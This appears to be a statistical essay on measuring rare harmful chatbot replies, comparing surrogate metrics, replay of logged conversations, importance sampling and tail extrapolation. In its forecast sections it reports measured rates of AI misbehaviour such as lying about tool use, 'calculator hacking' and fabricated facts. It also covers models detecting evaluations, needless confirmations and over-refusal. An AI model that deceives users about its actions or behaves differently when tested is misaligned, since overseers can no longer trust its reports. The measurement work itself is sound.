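Experiments need a separate estimate for each arm, so the labelling cost multiplies. Pinterest avoids this with a surrogate metric, a cheap measure that stands in for an expensive one. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, sort content into buckets by model score, often ten of equal width. They use the daily labelled sample to estimate what share of views in each bucket truly belongs to a category, such as AI-generated images. The estimate for an arm is then

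Σ (share of the arm's views in the bucket) × (calibrated rate in the bucket)

The same calibration, refreshed periodically, covers about 100 experiments and 250 arms a day, so no experiment needs its own labels. Labelling every arm every day would take about a billion labels per category per year.

A poor score is a much bigger problem here than in sampling, because labels from the experiment no longer correct its errors. If calmer wording alone moved half of the top 1% of turns into the low-score group, the surrogate estimate of harm would fall from 5 to 2.75 per 100,000.

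The surrogate can also miss a real improvement. If the risk score is based only on the user's message, random assignment gives both arms nearly the same scores at first, so the surrogate will show almost no effect however much safer the replies become.

In simulations in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), the bias grew in proportion to the part of the effect that bypasses the surrogate. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) used data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate's estimate was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic test designed to reveal such problems raised a warning in only 11% of random splits of the data.

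### Three experiments at Pinterest

Xu and colleagues compared the surrogate with direct labels in three experiments. Experiment A filtered two content categories out of a major recommendation surface by removing items that scored above a threshold. The surrogate used the same scores.

| Category | Direct labels | Reduction | Surrogate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61% to 2.91% | 19% | 3.81% to 2.78% | 27% |
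| 2 | 1.32% to 1.01% | 24% | 1.36% to 0.87% | 36% |

Both methods found large, significant reductions, but the surrogate overstated them by about half. Its estimate of 0.87% for that arm lies outside the 95% interval from direct labels, 0.91% to 1.11%, although Xu and colleagues write that all of its estimates lie within these intervals. The surrogate's reduction in percentage points is also just outside the range implied by direct labels in both categories, but the surrogate has sampling error of its own.

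*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation from advertising at Microsoft. A relevance score was accurate on average before the ads were filtered but 7 to 8 percentage points too high afterwards, though the model had not changed. Almost all of the error arose within score bins, because the ads that passed the filter were less relevant than other ads with similar scores.

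Filtering at Pinterest could cause a similar error in the opposite direction. When the filter removes a high-scoring recipe, the recommender may replace it with one that happens to score low. The low-score bucket then contains more recipes than its calibration assumes, so the surrogate overestimates the reduction. This explanation fits category 2, where most of the discrepancy is in the filtered arm. In category 1, more than half of it is in the control arm, so chance or a calibration that doesn't suit that surface may be a better explanation.

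Experiment B changed the design of a menu, which should not have affected either category, and neither method found a significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, but an insensitive metric would also have shown no significant difference.

Experiment C targeted a small part of category 1. Direct labels gave rates of 3.83% in the control arm and 3.67% in the treatment arm, and the difference was not significant. Xu and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.31, though their intervals imply about 0.10. The surrogate gave the same difference of 0.16 percentage points, but with a p-value below 0.001.

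### Whether ten days are ten pieces of evidence

The surrogate's p-value comes from a sign test on daily differences between the arms. If there is no effect, each day's difference should be equally likely to be positive or negative. Pinterest requires at least ten days. In a ten-day test, nine or more differences would have the same sign by chance 2.1% of the time.

Users generally stay in the same arm throughout the experiment, so ten days of data from one random assignment can't be treated as ten independent experiments. If the treatment arm happens to get slightly fewer people who like recipes, its daily difference from the control arm will tend to be negative for the whole period, even if the treatment does nothing.

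A chance imbalance that lasts throughout the experiment can cause many false alarms. Suppose it accounts for half of the variance in the daily differences, and the other half is noise that is independent from day to day. Every number of negative days from zero to ten is then equally likely, so at least nine of the ten days share a sign in 4 of 11 cases, a false-alarm rate of 36%. If the imbalance accounts for only a tenth of the variance, the rate is still about 7%.

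Xu and colleagues applied the sign test to Experiment B as a check and got p-values of 0.75 and 0.25. A test with a 36% false-alarm rate would pass two independent checks about 40% of the time, so these results are weak evidence that the test is reliable. A better check would split users at random into hundreds of pairs of arms that receive the same version, and count how often the sign test reports an effect. A longer experiment does not solve the problem, because a lasting imbalance or a surrogate error that favours one arm produces the same sign day after day.

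### What the audits cover

In about 300 audits, the surrogate's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labels 92% of the time. It overlapped the interval from direct labels 96% of the time, a figure Xu and colleagues consider easier to interpret. But accurate, independent intervals of similar width should overlap about 99% of the time, so there were probably real disagreements in a few audits.

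The 300 audits also include daily checks of the whole platform, where no intervention makes the traffic differ from the calibration data. Xu and colleagues don't say how many of the audits were on experiment arms. More importantly, the audits compare levels, not differences between arms. In Experiment A, all four pairs of intervals overlap, even though the surrogate overstated both reductions by half.

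The categories in these experiments also make up 1% to 4% of views, so they are 200 to 800 times as common as the harm in the running example. When a harm is that rare, the low-score bucket is very hard to calibrate. If the bucket's true rate is 0.5 per 100,000, estimating it to within 50% requires about 15 harmful turns, and finding them means labeling about 3 million turns from that bucket. Xu and colleagues treat the language model's labels as correct, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make the bucket look about 200 times as harmful as it is.

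A developer can correct a surrogate by labelling a sample of turns from each arm. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) does this for trials that use a language model to score essays. Humans score a separate sample of essays from each arm, with more drawn from groups where the model's errors vary most. The paper then applies the same correction as basic prediction-powered inference, which keeps the estimated treatment effect unbiased. Chen also recommends correcting with labels from the same experiment, but warns that intervals can be too narrow when few labelled cases have the outcome.

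When a harm is rare, the correction removes most of the reduction in labels. A surrogate that predicts the same rate for every turn in a bucket can't distinguish harmful turns from harmless ones within it, so the corrected estimate needs as many labels as ordinary sampling by risk score. If the top 1% of turns contain 90% of the harm, detecting the halving takes about 158,000 labels per arm. The developer can still use the uncorrected surrogate to choose which experiments get those labels, as long as some go to experiments where the surrogate shows no change.

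## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Every live experiment gives some users the version that turns out to be worse. A developer can avoid this by replaying old conversations. They take a random sample of past turns, keep each conversation up to the user's message, and have the new model write a reply in place of the original. No user sees the new replies. A grader labels them, and the share labelled harmful is a forecast of the new model's rate of harmful replies after release.

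Williams and colleagues also search the replayed replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody is tracking yet and write a grader prompt for anything they find. After release, they check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

Replay lets the developer test any number of candidate models on the same conversation openings without waiting for new user traffic. It doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, however. Measuring a rate of 5 per 100,000 to within 20% still takes about 1.9 million graded replies.

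The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. Suppose a user talks the old model into giving dangerous help over five turns, but the new model would have stopped the attempt at the second. A replay of the fifth turn starts after the old model has already begun to comply, so it may overstate the harm. A replay can also understate the harm if the new model leads users into dangerous conversations that the old model never started, because those conversations aren't in the logs. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

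Real openings also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test.

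### Two models on the same openings

If the developer replays the same openings with both the old and the new model, each opening yields a pair of labels. Pairs with the same label contribute nothing to the difference between the models, so only openings on which exactly one model fails matter. With p₁ and p₂ as the two harm rates and p₁₂ as the share of openings on which both models fail, the number of openings needed is

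n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This is the formula for two separate arms with 2p₁₂ subtracted, so the saving depends on how often both models fail on the same opening. In the table, some openings are risky and the rest never get a harmful reply. The new model halves the chance of a harmful reply to each risky opening. The overall rates are always 5 per 100,000 for the old model and 2.5 per 100,000 for the new one.

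| Old model's chance of failing on a risky opening | Openings on which both fail, per 100,000 | Openings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 | 940,000 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 880,000 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 630,000 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 310,000 |

Pairing saves a lot of data only if the risky openings reliably produce harmful replies. If most harmful replies come from openings that usually get a safe answer, the two models will seldom both give a harmful reply to the same opening. A developer can check this by running the old model ten more times on each opening that produced a harmful reply.

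In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's replayed replies with its original ones. Accounting for the pairing did not seem to meaningfully change the range of differences that chance could explain. This would be expected if most failures happened by chance, but OpenAI didn't publish the overlap between failures in the original and replayed replies.

Using the same conversation openings for both models makes the comparison fairer, even when it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, because any flaw in the simulation affects both models and much of its effect may cancel.

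OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a paired design for the company's internal coding work. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continued the same tasks, which came from a mixture of both models' earlier work, so neither model continued only its own work. A monitor scored misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in several categories, nearly always at low severity. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

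### How well OpenAI's forecasts did

Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in their Thinking versions. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of disallowed content and nine of deception and similar faults, such as inventing the results of a tool. For each of the last three models, they replayed the previous model's conversations and compared the resulting forecasts with the rates after release. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the results.

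Replay's most favourable result concerns the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed. Categories covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay gave the right direction in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%).

With only 13 cases, the exact 95% intervals are wide, at 64% to 99.8% for replay and 25% to 81% for the difficult prompts. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts missed were ties on extremism, where neither model had failed on any prompt. Nine of the 13 cases came from the retrospective analyses.

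A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change by that much. Over all 27 comparable cases, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. By the published rates, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases. In seven of those, the real rate changed by at least that much in the predicted direction. In two, it moved the other way, once only slightly.

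Some of these errors would have been falsely reassuring. For GPT-5.2, replay showed unsafe replies on self-harm falling from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. Help with violent wrongdoing fell from 14.8 to 6.2 in replay but rose from 19.7 to 24.9 in real use.

The table gives three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worse ones, per 100,000 turns.

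| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast showed this behaviour nearly disappearing, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

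Across all three models, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. Both figures make the forecasts look better than they are. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

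Williams and colleagues' main statistical test compared replay's accuracy with that of assuming nothing changes. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). They point out that it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold. But the assumption of no change is bound to be wrong in those categories, and replay was more accurate in only three of the other nine.

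The test used the negative log-likelihood, a score that measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. Common behaviours dominate this score. Replay's loss on fabricated facts alone is larger than its whole deficit, and its gain on lying about tools, its best forecast, nearly offsets that loss. An error on self-harm counts about one seven-hundredth as much as the error on fabricated facts, so the test provides very little evidence either way about the rare harms that matter most. On the 11 categories of disallowed content combined, replay and the assumption of no change score almost the same.

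### An amended forecast

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by publicly filing their forecasts and tests before seeing the results. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

They then found two mistakes, and correcting them weakened the case for replay. One had made the difficult prompts look less accurate than they were. The other, a copying error, had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse.

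| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, results seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release were not significantly better than either alternative. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcome, so they say the final 0.047 should not count as a confirmed result. They deserve credit for publishing all three rows rather than only the last.

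### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product (environment error) or because people talk to the new model about different things (prompt-shift error). Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations from after its release. Any gap between the replayed replies and the real ones must come from the environment or from chance. The gap between GPT-5.4's replies to openings from its own conversations and its replies to those from GPT-5.2's measures the prompt shift.

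The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If a poor simulation halves the measured rate and the old openings double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves real users, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can improve a simulation but can't know what users will ask next month. Still, the 2.5-fold figure comes from two similar models in the same product, and a major new feature could bring conversations unlike any in the logs.

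The newer evidence on the environment is better but incomplete. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports a median environment error of 1.2-fold for GPT-5.5, with the larger errors mostly in rare categories and mostly consistent with chance. But when a harm is rare, even a large error can be consistent with chance. If the real and simulated samples each contain about ten harmful replies, as they would with 200,000 turns each and a rate of 5 per 100,000, a gap of up to 2.1-fold in either direction falls within OpenAI's 90% range for noise. OpenAI also could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real traffic, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

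To estimate rates in production, a simulation must also include the safeguards used there. The forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card cover the model alone, and OpenAI expected lower rates in production, where other systems block some harmful replies. If the intervention in the running example were a filter outside the model, a replay without that filter would show no effect.

Tools are harder to simulate than chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and letting an untested model act on live systems would risk causing the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 internal coding tasks. They gave this model the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then compared real and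 simulated continuations and tried to identify the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Realistic transcripts don't guarantee accurate rates, since a difference that affects one task in 10,000 would hardly change the realism score. More direct evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in real and simulated tasks ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI).

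### Replay without private logs

Outside researchers can't see a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

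An outside auditor usually can't read the model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the deception categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes in more detail where the public data fail. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. For the six categories most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and calculator hacking, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Even so, replaying WildChat conversations revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly the rate seen in real use. A replay can therefore expose a fault that was absent from the original conversations.

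Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with 10,000 prompts each and GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. They are unsure why. Both methods may mostly reflect common faults such as poor refusals and invented facts, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about severe harm. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although another OpenAI judge gave nearly the same order.

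A public replay is still not precise enough for the running example. With 100,000 replies from each model, it would have about a 15% chance of detecting the halving, the same as a live experiment of that size.

### Finding a behaviour that nobody is tracking

If the audit flags a new misbehaviour only after it appears ten times in 700,000 conversations, it reliably finds only behaviours that occur at least 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations. At lower rates, the chance of reaching ten appearances falls steeply.

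| True rate per 100,000 | Expected appearances in 700,000 | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | Over 99.9% |
| 2.86 | 20 | 99.5% |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 7 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.3% |

The threshold always corresponds to about 20 expected appearances in the sample, so the threshold rate is inversely proportional to the sample size. With the 200,000 conversations available for each of the earlier models, it is 10 per 100,000. Lowering it to one per million would take 20 million conversations. A more sensitive audit would also lower it. If one appearance were enough for the audit to detect a behaviour, 700,000 conversations would reliably reveal any behaviour with a rate above about 0.8 per 100,000.

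A grader looking for a known behaviour can count cases that an open-ended search would overlook, which makes it possible to measure somewhat lower rates. OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate it could measure in its experiments was about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 700,000 conversations contain only three or four cases. If a grader finds three, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.09 to 1.25 per 100,000.

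### Raising the odds of a harmful reply

For rarer failures, researchers can study how likely a model is to fail on a given prompt. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth attempt, because it generates its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its most likely answer, but it complied with 74% at least once over 10,000 attempts at each.

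Sampling 10,000 replies per prompt is expensive, so the paper uses importance sampling. It makes an unsafe variant of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusal less likely. The variant writes the replies, and each harmful one counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ hᵢ × P(reply i from the original) / P(reply i from the variant)

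Here k is the number of replies, and hᵢ is 1 if reply i is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the variant once in five. If every harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely from the variant, each counts as 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 replies from the variant will be harmful, so the estimate is about (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies.

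In practice the ratios vary enormously because each is a product over all the words in a reply, so a few replies can dominate the estimate. The paper reduces this problem by blending the variant with the original model, or by letting the variant write only the start of a reply. Its estimates then match those from brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. That check covers probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, since the brute-force runs had only 10,000 replies each. The paper also gives estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too small to check this way.

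The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors usually don't have. The tests covered only single-turn requests and models that don't reason before answering.

A larger obstacle to using these figures for traffic is that similar prompts can have very different probabilities. Harmless-looking rewordings shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the worst of 25 paraphrases.

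The traffic-wide rate is the average of these probabilities over all real openings, so it depends on which openings people produce. Suppose all the harm in the running example comes from openings with a 50% chance of a harmful reply, which make up one opening in 10,000. Even if the developer knew the exact probability for every sampled opening, they would need about 960,000 openings to include enough risky ones to measure the rate to within 20%. If the same overall rate came from openings with a 1% chance each, about 19,000 openings would be enough. But estimating each probability from 500 replies would mean grading 9.6 million replies, five times as many as in an ordinary replay.

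Replaying random openings with the unsafe variant and taking one weighted reply from each would be more efficient. If the variant raised the chance of harm from 1% to 50% on every risky opening, and all harmful replies to them had the same weight, about 38,000 graded replies would be enough, instead of 1.9 million. Real weights would vary far more. A variant that complies with more requests for weapons may also not be more likely to support a user's delusions. Williams and colleagues suggest similar future work that would skew the sample towards misbehaviour and correct for the skew.

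### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the same probabilities to forecast how likely the worst prompts in a much larger set are to produce a failure. They found that the probability of failure on the riskiest prompt, q, tends to grow with the number of prompts, and that −ln q shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

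Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance, q, of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −ln q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives 5.18 for 10,000 prompts, or a chance of 0.56%, and a chance of 2.1% for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set, which they justify with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The forecast is therefore sensitive to which ten prompts those happen to be.

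They tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 requests, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all their settings for this task. Most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating replies. In a smaller test with sampled replies, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

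Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts that fail more often than a set threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful reply among n prompts, which they call aggregate risk. Their simulated deployments were up to 1,000 times larger than the test sets, but still far smaller than a large chatbot's daily traffic. They did not study what happens if real prompts differ from the test prompts.

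The aggregate risk is useful for an event that should never happen, but it is a poor measure of a harm that already happens every day. At a rate of 5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, the chance of at least one in 100,000 turns is 99.3%. Halving the rate lowers that chance only to 92%, and over a million turns the chance is practically 100% at either rate.

These forecasts also apply only to the kind of prompt in the test set. If requests for a nerve agent succeed 1 time in 1,000 on average, and one real turn in a million is such a request, the rate across all traffic is one in a billion turns. Extrapolation doesn't measure how common these requests are, but a developer can find out from a random sample of real conversations or, for requests this rare, by searching the logs.

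## Comparing two safety interventions and judging published claims

The amount of data needed in the running example depends mostly on how the developer identifies harmful replies. The table shows how much data each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 5 to 2.5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns.

| Method | Needed per arm | Assumptions, the same in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels on random turns | 940,000 labelled turns | The labels contain no errors |
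| Perfect labels on turns chosen by risk score | 158,000 labelled turns | The riskiest 1% of turns contain 90% of the harm |
| Imperfect grader on random turns | 32 million graded turns | The grader flags 90% of harmful turns and 0.1% of harmless ones, and nobody checks the flags |
| Thumbs-down alone | 62 billion turns | Users give a thumbs-down to 5% of harmful replies and 0.5% of harmless ones |

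All four rows treat turns as independent, so the figures are too low if a few users receive much of the harm.

A good risk score reduces the number of labels needed, but not the amount of traffic. The second design takes about 37,000 of its labels from the riskiest 1% of turns, so each arm needs at least 3.7 million turns. For a small product, labeling every turn may be easier.

### Choosing between two interventions

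Suppose intervention A cuts the harm by 50% and intervention B cuts it by 60%, to 2.5 and 2 per 100,000 turns. Telling them apart takes about 14 million perfectly labelled turns per arm, 15 times as many as showing that A works at all. Using the same risk score to choose which turns to label reduces this to about 2.4 million labels. With the imperfect grader, each arm needs about 790 million turns. With thumbs-down feedback alone, each arm needs 1.5 trillion turns, and the two together would need more than three years of ChatGPT's traffic at its June 2025 volume.

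If intervention B shows a significant improvement over the old version and intervention A does not, that is weak evidence that B is better than A. With 940,000 turns in each of the three arms, if both interventions halve the harm, about 18% of the time only one of them will show a significant result.

The developer may not need to prove which intervention is better. If A and B cost the same and annoy users equally, it makes sense to launch whichever had fewer harmful turns. With 940,000 turns per arm, this rule picks B, the better one, about 77% of the time, and choosing A would add only 0.5 harmful replies per 100,000. Raising the chance of picking B to 95% takes about 4.9 million turns per arm.

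Using both interventions may be better still. If they work independently, together they reduce the harm rate to 1 per 100,000. Showing that A and B together beat A alone takes only about 1.2 million turns per arm.

If both interventions are filters that block finished replies, the developer can run them on the same stored replies from the old version. If one filter's misses are unrelated to the other's, detecting a difference between the filters takes about 390 harmful replies, or about 7.8 million random turns. If B blocks everything that A blocks and more, 1.6 million turns are enough. This comparison doesn't measure how users change their behavior after a filter blocks a reply.

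Only a few organisations could run the full comparison on live users. The 28 million turns it needs were about 15 minutes of ChatGPT traffic in June 2025, so the main constraint for OpenAI is labelling. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and used a separate grader for each of 20 categories. If every grader read every sampled reply, the graders made about 14 million judgements in total, half as many as this comparison needs for a single harm. Pinterest labels about a million items a day, according to Xu and colleagues, so the 4.7 million risk-weighted labels would take its full capacity for about five days.

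A company whose chatbot produces 100,000 turns a day would need more than nine months to collect 28 million turns. If it can label every turn accurately, it could find out in about 19 days whether one of the interventions halves the rate of harmful outputs, but it will have to choose between the two on other grounds.

### Costs show up before benefits

Safeguards often make a chatbot refuse more harmless requests. If refusals rise from 1% to 1.1% of turns, an experiment with about 165,000 turns per arm has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the safeguard also halves the rate of harmful replies, the same experiment has only about a 22% chance of detecting that. It would show about 165 extra refusals and about four fewer harmful replies.

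Many product teams launch a change only if it has a significant benefit and no significant drawback. In this experiment, the safeguard would meet both conditions about 4% of the time.

Grader errors widen the gap. If the refusal grader also catches 90% of cases and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, detecting the rise in refusals takes about 200,000 turns per arm. The harm experiment takes 32 million, 160 times as many. The human checks in *Blind Refusal* suggest that refusals are also easier to recognise than harm.

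Company announcements show the same imbalance. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. It is easier to count how often safeguards trigger than to measure how much harm they prevent.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This figure doesn't measure how much more harm they prevent, because a stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. If the old filter blocked 10 requests, 8 of them harmful, and the new one blocked 100, 16 of them harmful, total blocking would rise tenfold but the number of harmful requests blocked would only double. OpenAI acknowledges the friction for harmless users and lets them retry on a less capable model.

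### Decision rules that allow for the imbalance

A developer can decide in advance how large an increase in refusals to accept, instead of rejecting the safeguard for any significant increase. If the true refusal rate is still 1%, ruling out a rise to more than 1.2% takes about 37,000 turns per arm with a one-sided 5% test. If the true rate has risen to 1.1%, the same test needs about 156,000 turns per arm.

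A non-inferiority test also sets a lower standard for harm. If the safeguard halves harm, showing that it doesn't raise harm by more than 20% takes about 480,000 turns per arm, half as many as showing that it lowers harm. This may be enough evidence to launch a cheap safeguard that did well in offline tests. The developer can keep some users on the old version after launch and continue counting harmful outputs. Removing a safeguard should require stronger evidence, because a small experiment will usually fail to detect the extra harm.

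Readers can judge the result only if the margin is public. In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time. The company reported that replies in everyday chats remained "broadly comparable" and that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. If this finding came from 400 comparisons that split evenly, up to 55% of users could still prefer replies without the summaries.

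Arroyo Gallego and colleagues found that giving models a description of the user's state, with instructions on how to respond to it, cut the cost of single replies by 22% to 47%. They declined to call this an efficiency gain because they had not shown that the replies were still as correct.

**Severity weights.** The safeguard in the refusal example causes 40 extra refusals for every harmful reply it prevents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the harm is. Most people would accept 40 needless refusals to prevent one reply that helps someone attempt suicide, but probably not to prevent one crude joke.

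Weights can also combine several harms into one score. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of unsafe replies on self-harm fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000, while the rate on harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4. The unweighted total rose by 6.1. If one unsafe reply on self-harm counts as much as ten on harassment, the total falls by 5.6. The result switches from a rise to a fall when the self-harm weight passes about 5.7, so the developer should choose the weights before seeing the data.

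Weighting doesn't remove the shortage of data on the rare harm. If each model has 700,000 turns, the 95% interval for the weighted change runs from a fall of 29 to a rise of 18. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from self-harm, because its weight also multiplies its sampling error.

**Pooling related categories.** A hierarchical model estimates the effects in several categories jointly. It assumes the effects vary around a common average and pulls each category's estimate towards that average, most strongly for categories with few cases. The table shows an invented experiment with equal arms. The model assumes that, in most categories, the true ratio of new harm to old is within a factor of 1.5 of the typical ratio.

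| Category | Harmful turns, old and new | Reduction, estimated alone | Reduction, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 12 and 9 | 25% | 44% |
| Mental health | 18 and 8 | 56% | 49% |
| Emotional reliance | 90 and 45 | 50% | 49% |

On its own, the self-harm result is compatible with anything from a 68% fall to a 78% rise. Pooling the categories narrows the interval to a fall of between 8% and 66%, but most of the added information comes from the emotional reliance category. If the model instead allows the ratios to differ from the typical one by a factor of about 7, the estimated fall in self-harm shrinks to 29% and the interval again includes a rise. Three categories are too few to show which assumption is right.

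Rates for harm categories that seem related don't always change in the same direction. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the emotional reliance rate more than doubled while the self-harm rate fell slightly. Pooling the two categories would have pulled the estimated change in self-harm towards an increase. Xu and colleagues see a similar risk at Pinterest, where art may be AI-generated more often than home decor with the same score. They suggest partial pooling, a compromise between one estimate for all groups and a separate one for each, but haven't deployed it.

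**Evidence from replay.** Suppose replay predicted that the safeguard would halve the harm, and a live experiment with 165,000 turns per arm then had eight harmful turns in the old arm and four in the new one. With no prior leaning either way, the live data alone give about an 87% probability that the safeguard reduces harm. Williams and colleagues' forecasts had a median error of about 1.5-fold. If errors in the predicted ratio are that size and follow a bell curve on a log scale, adding the forecast raises the probability to 95%.

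However, a bell curve that narrow would produce a 21-fold error less than once in a million forecasts, and Williams and colleagues had one among 20 categories. Doubling the spread of the errors lowers the combined probability to 90%. A distribution that gives extreme errors a higher probability would be better still, because live data could then override a badly wrong forecast.

### Testing the reported rates

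Readers can check some published differences themselves. The table is based on Williams and colleagues' rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, as if each rate came from 700,000 independent turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Ratio | 95% interval | Distinguishable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.45 to 1.23 | No |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.49 | 0.89 to 2.48 | No |
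| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.13 | 0.99 to 1.30 | No |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 1.24 | 1.12 to 1.38 | Yes |
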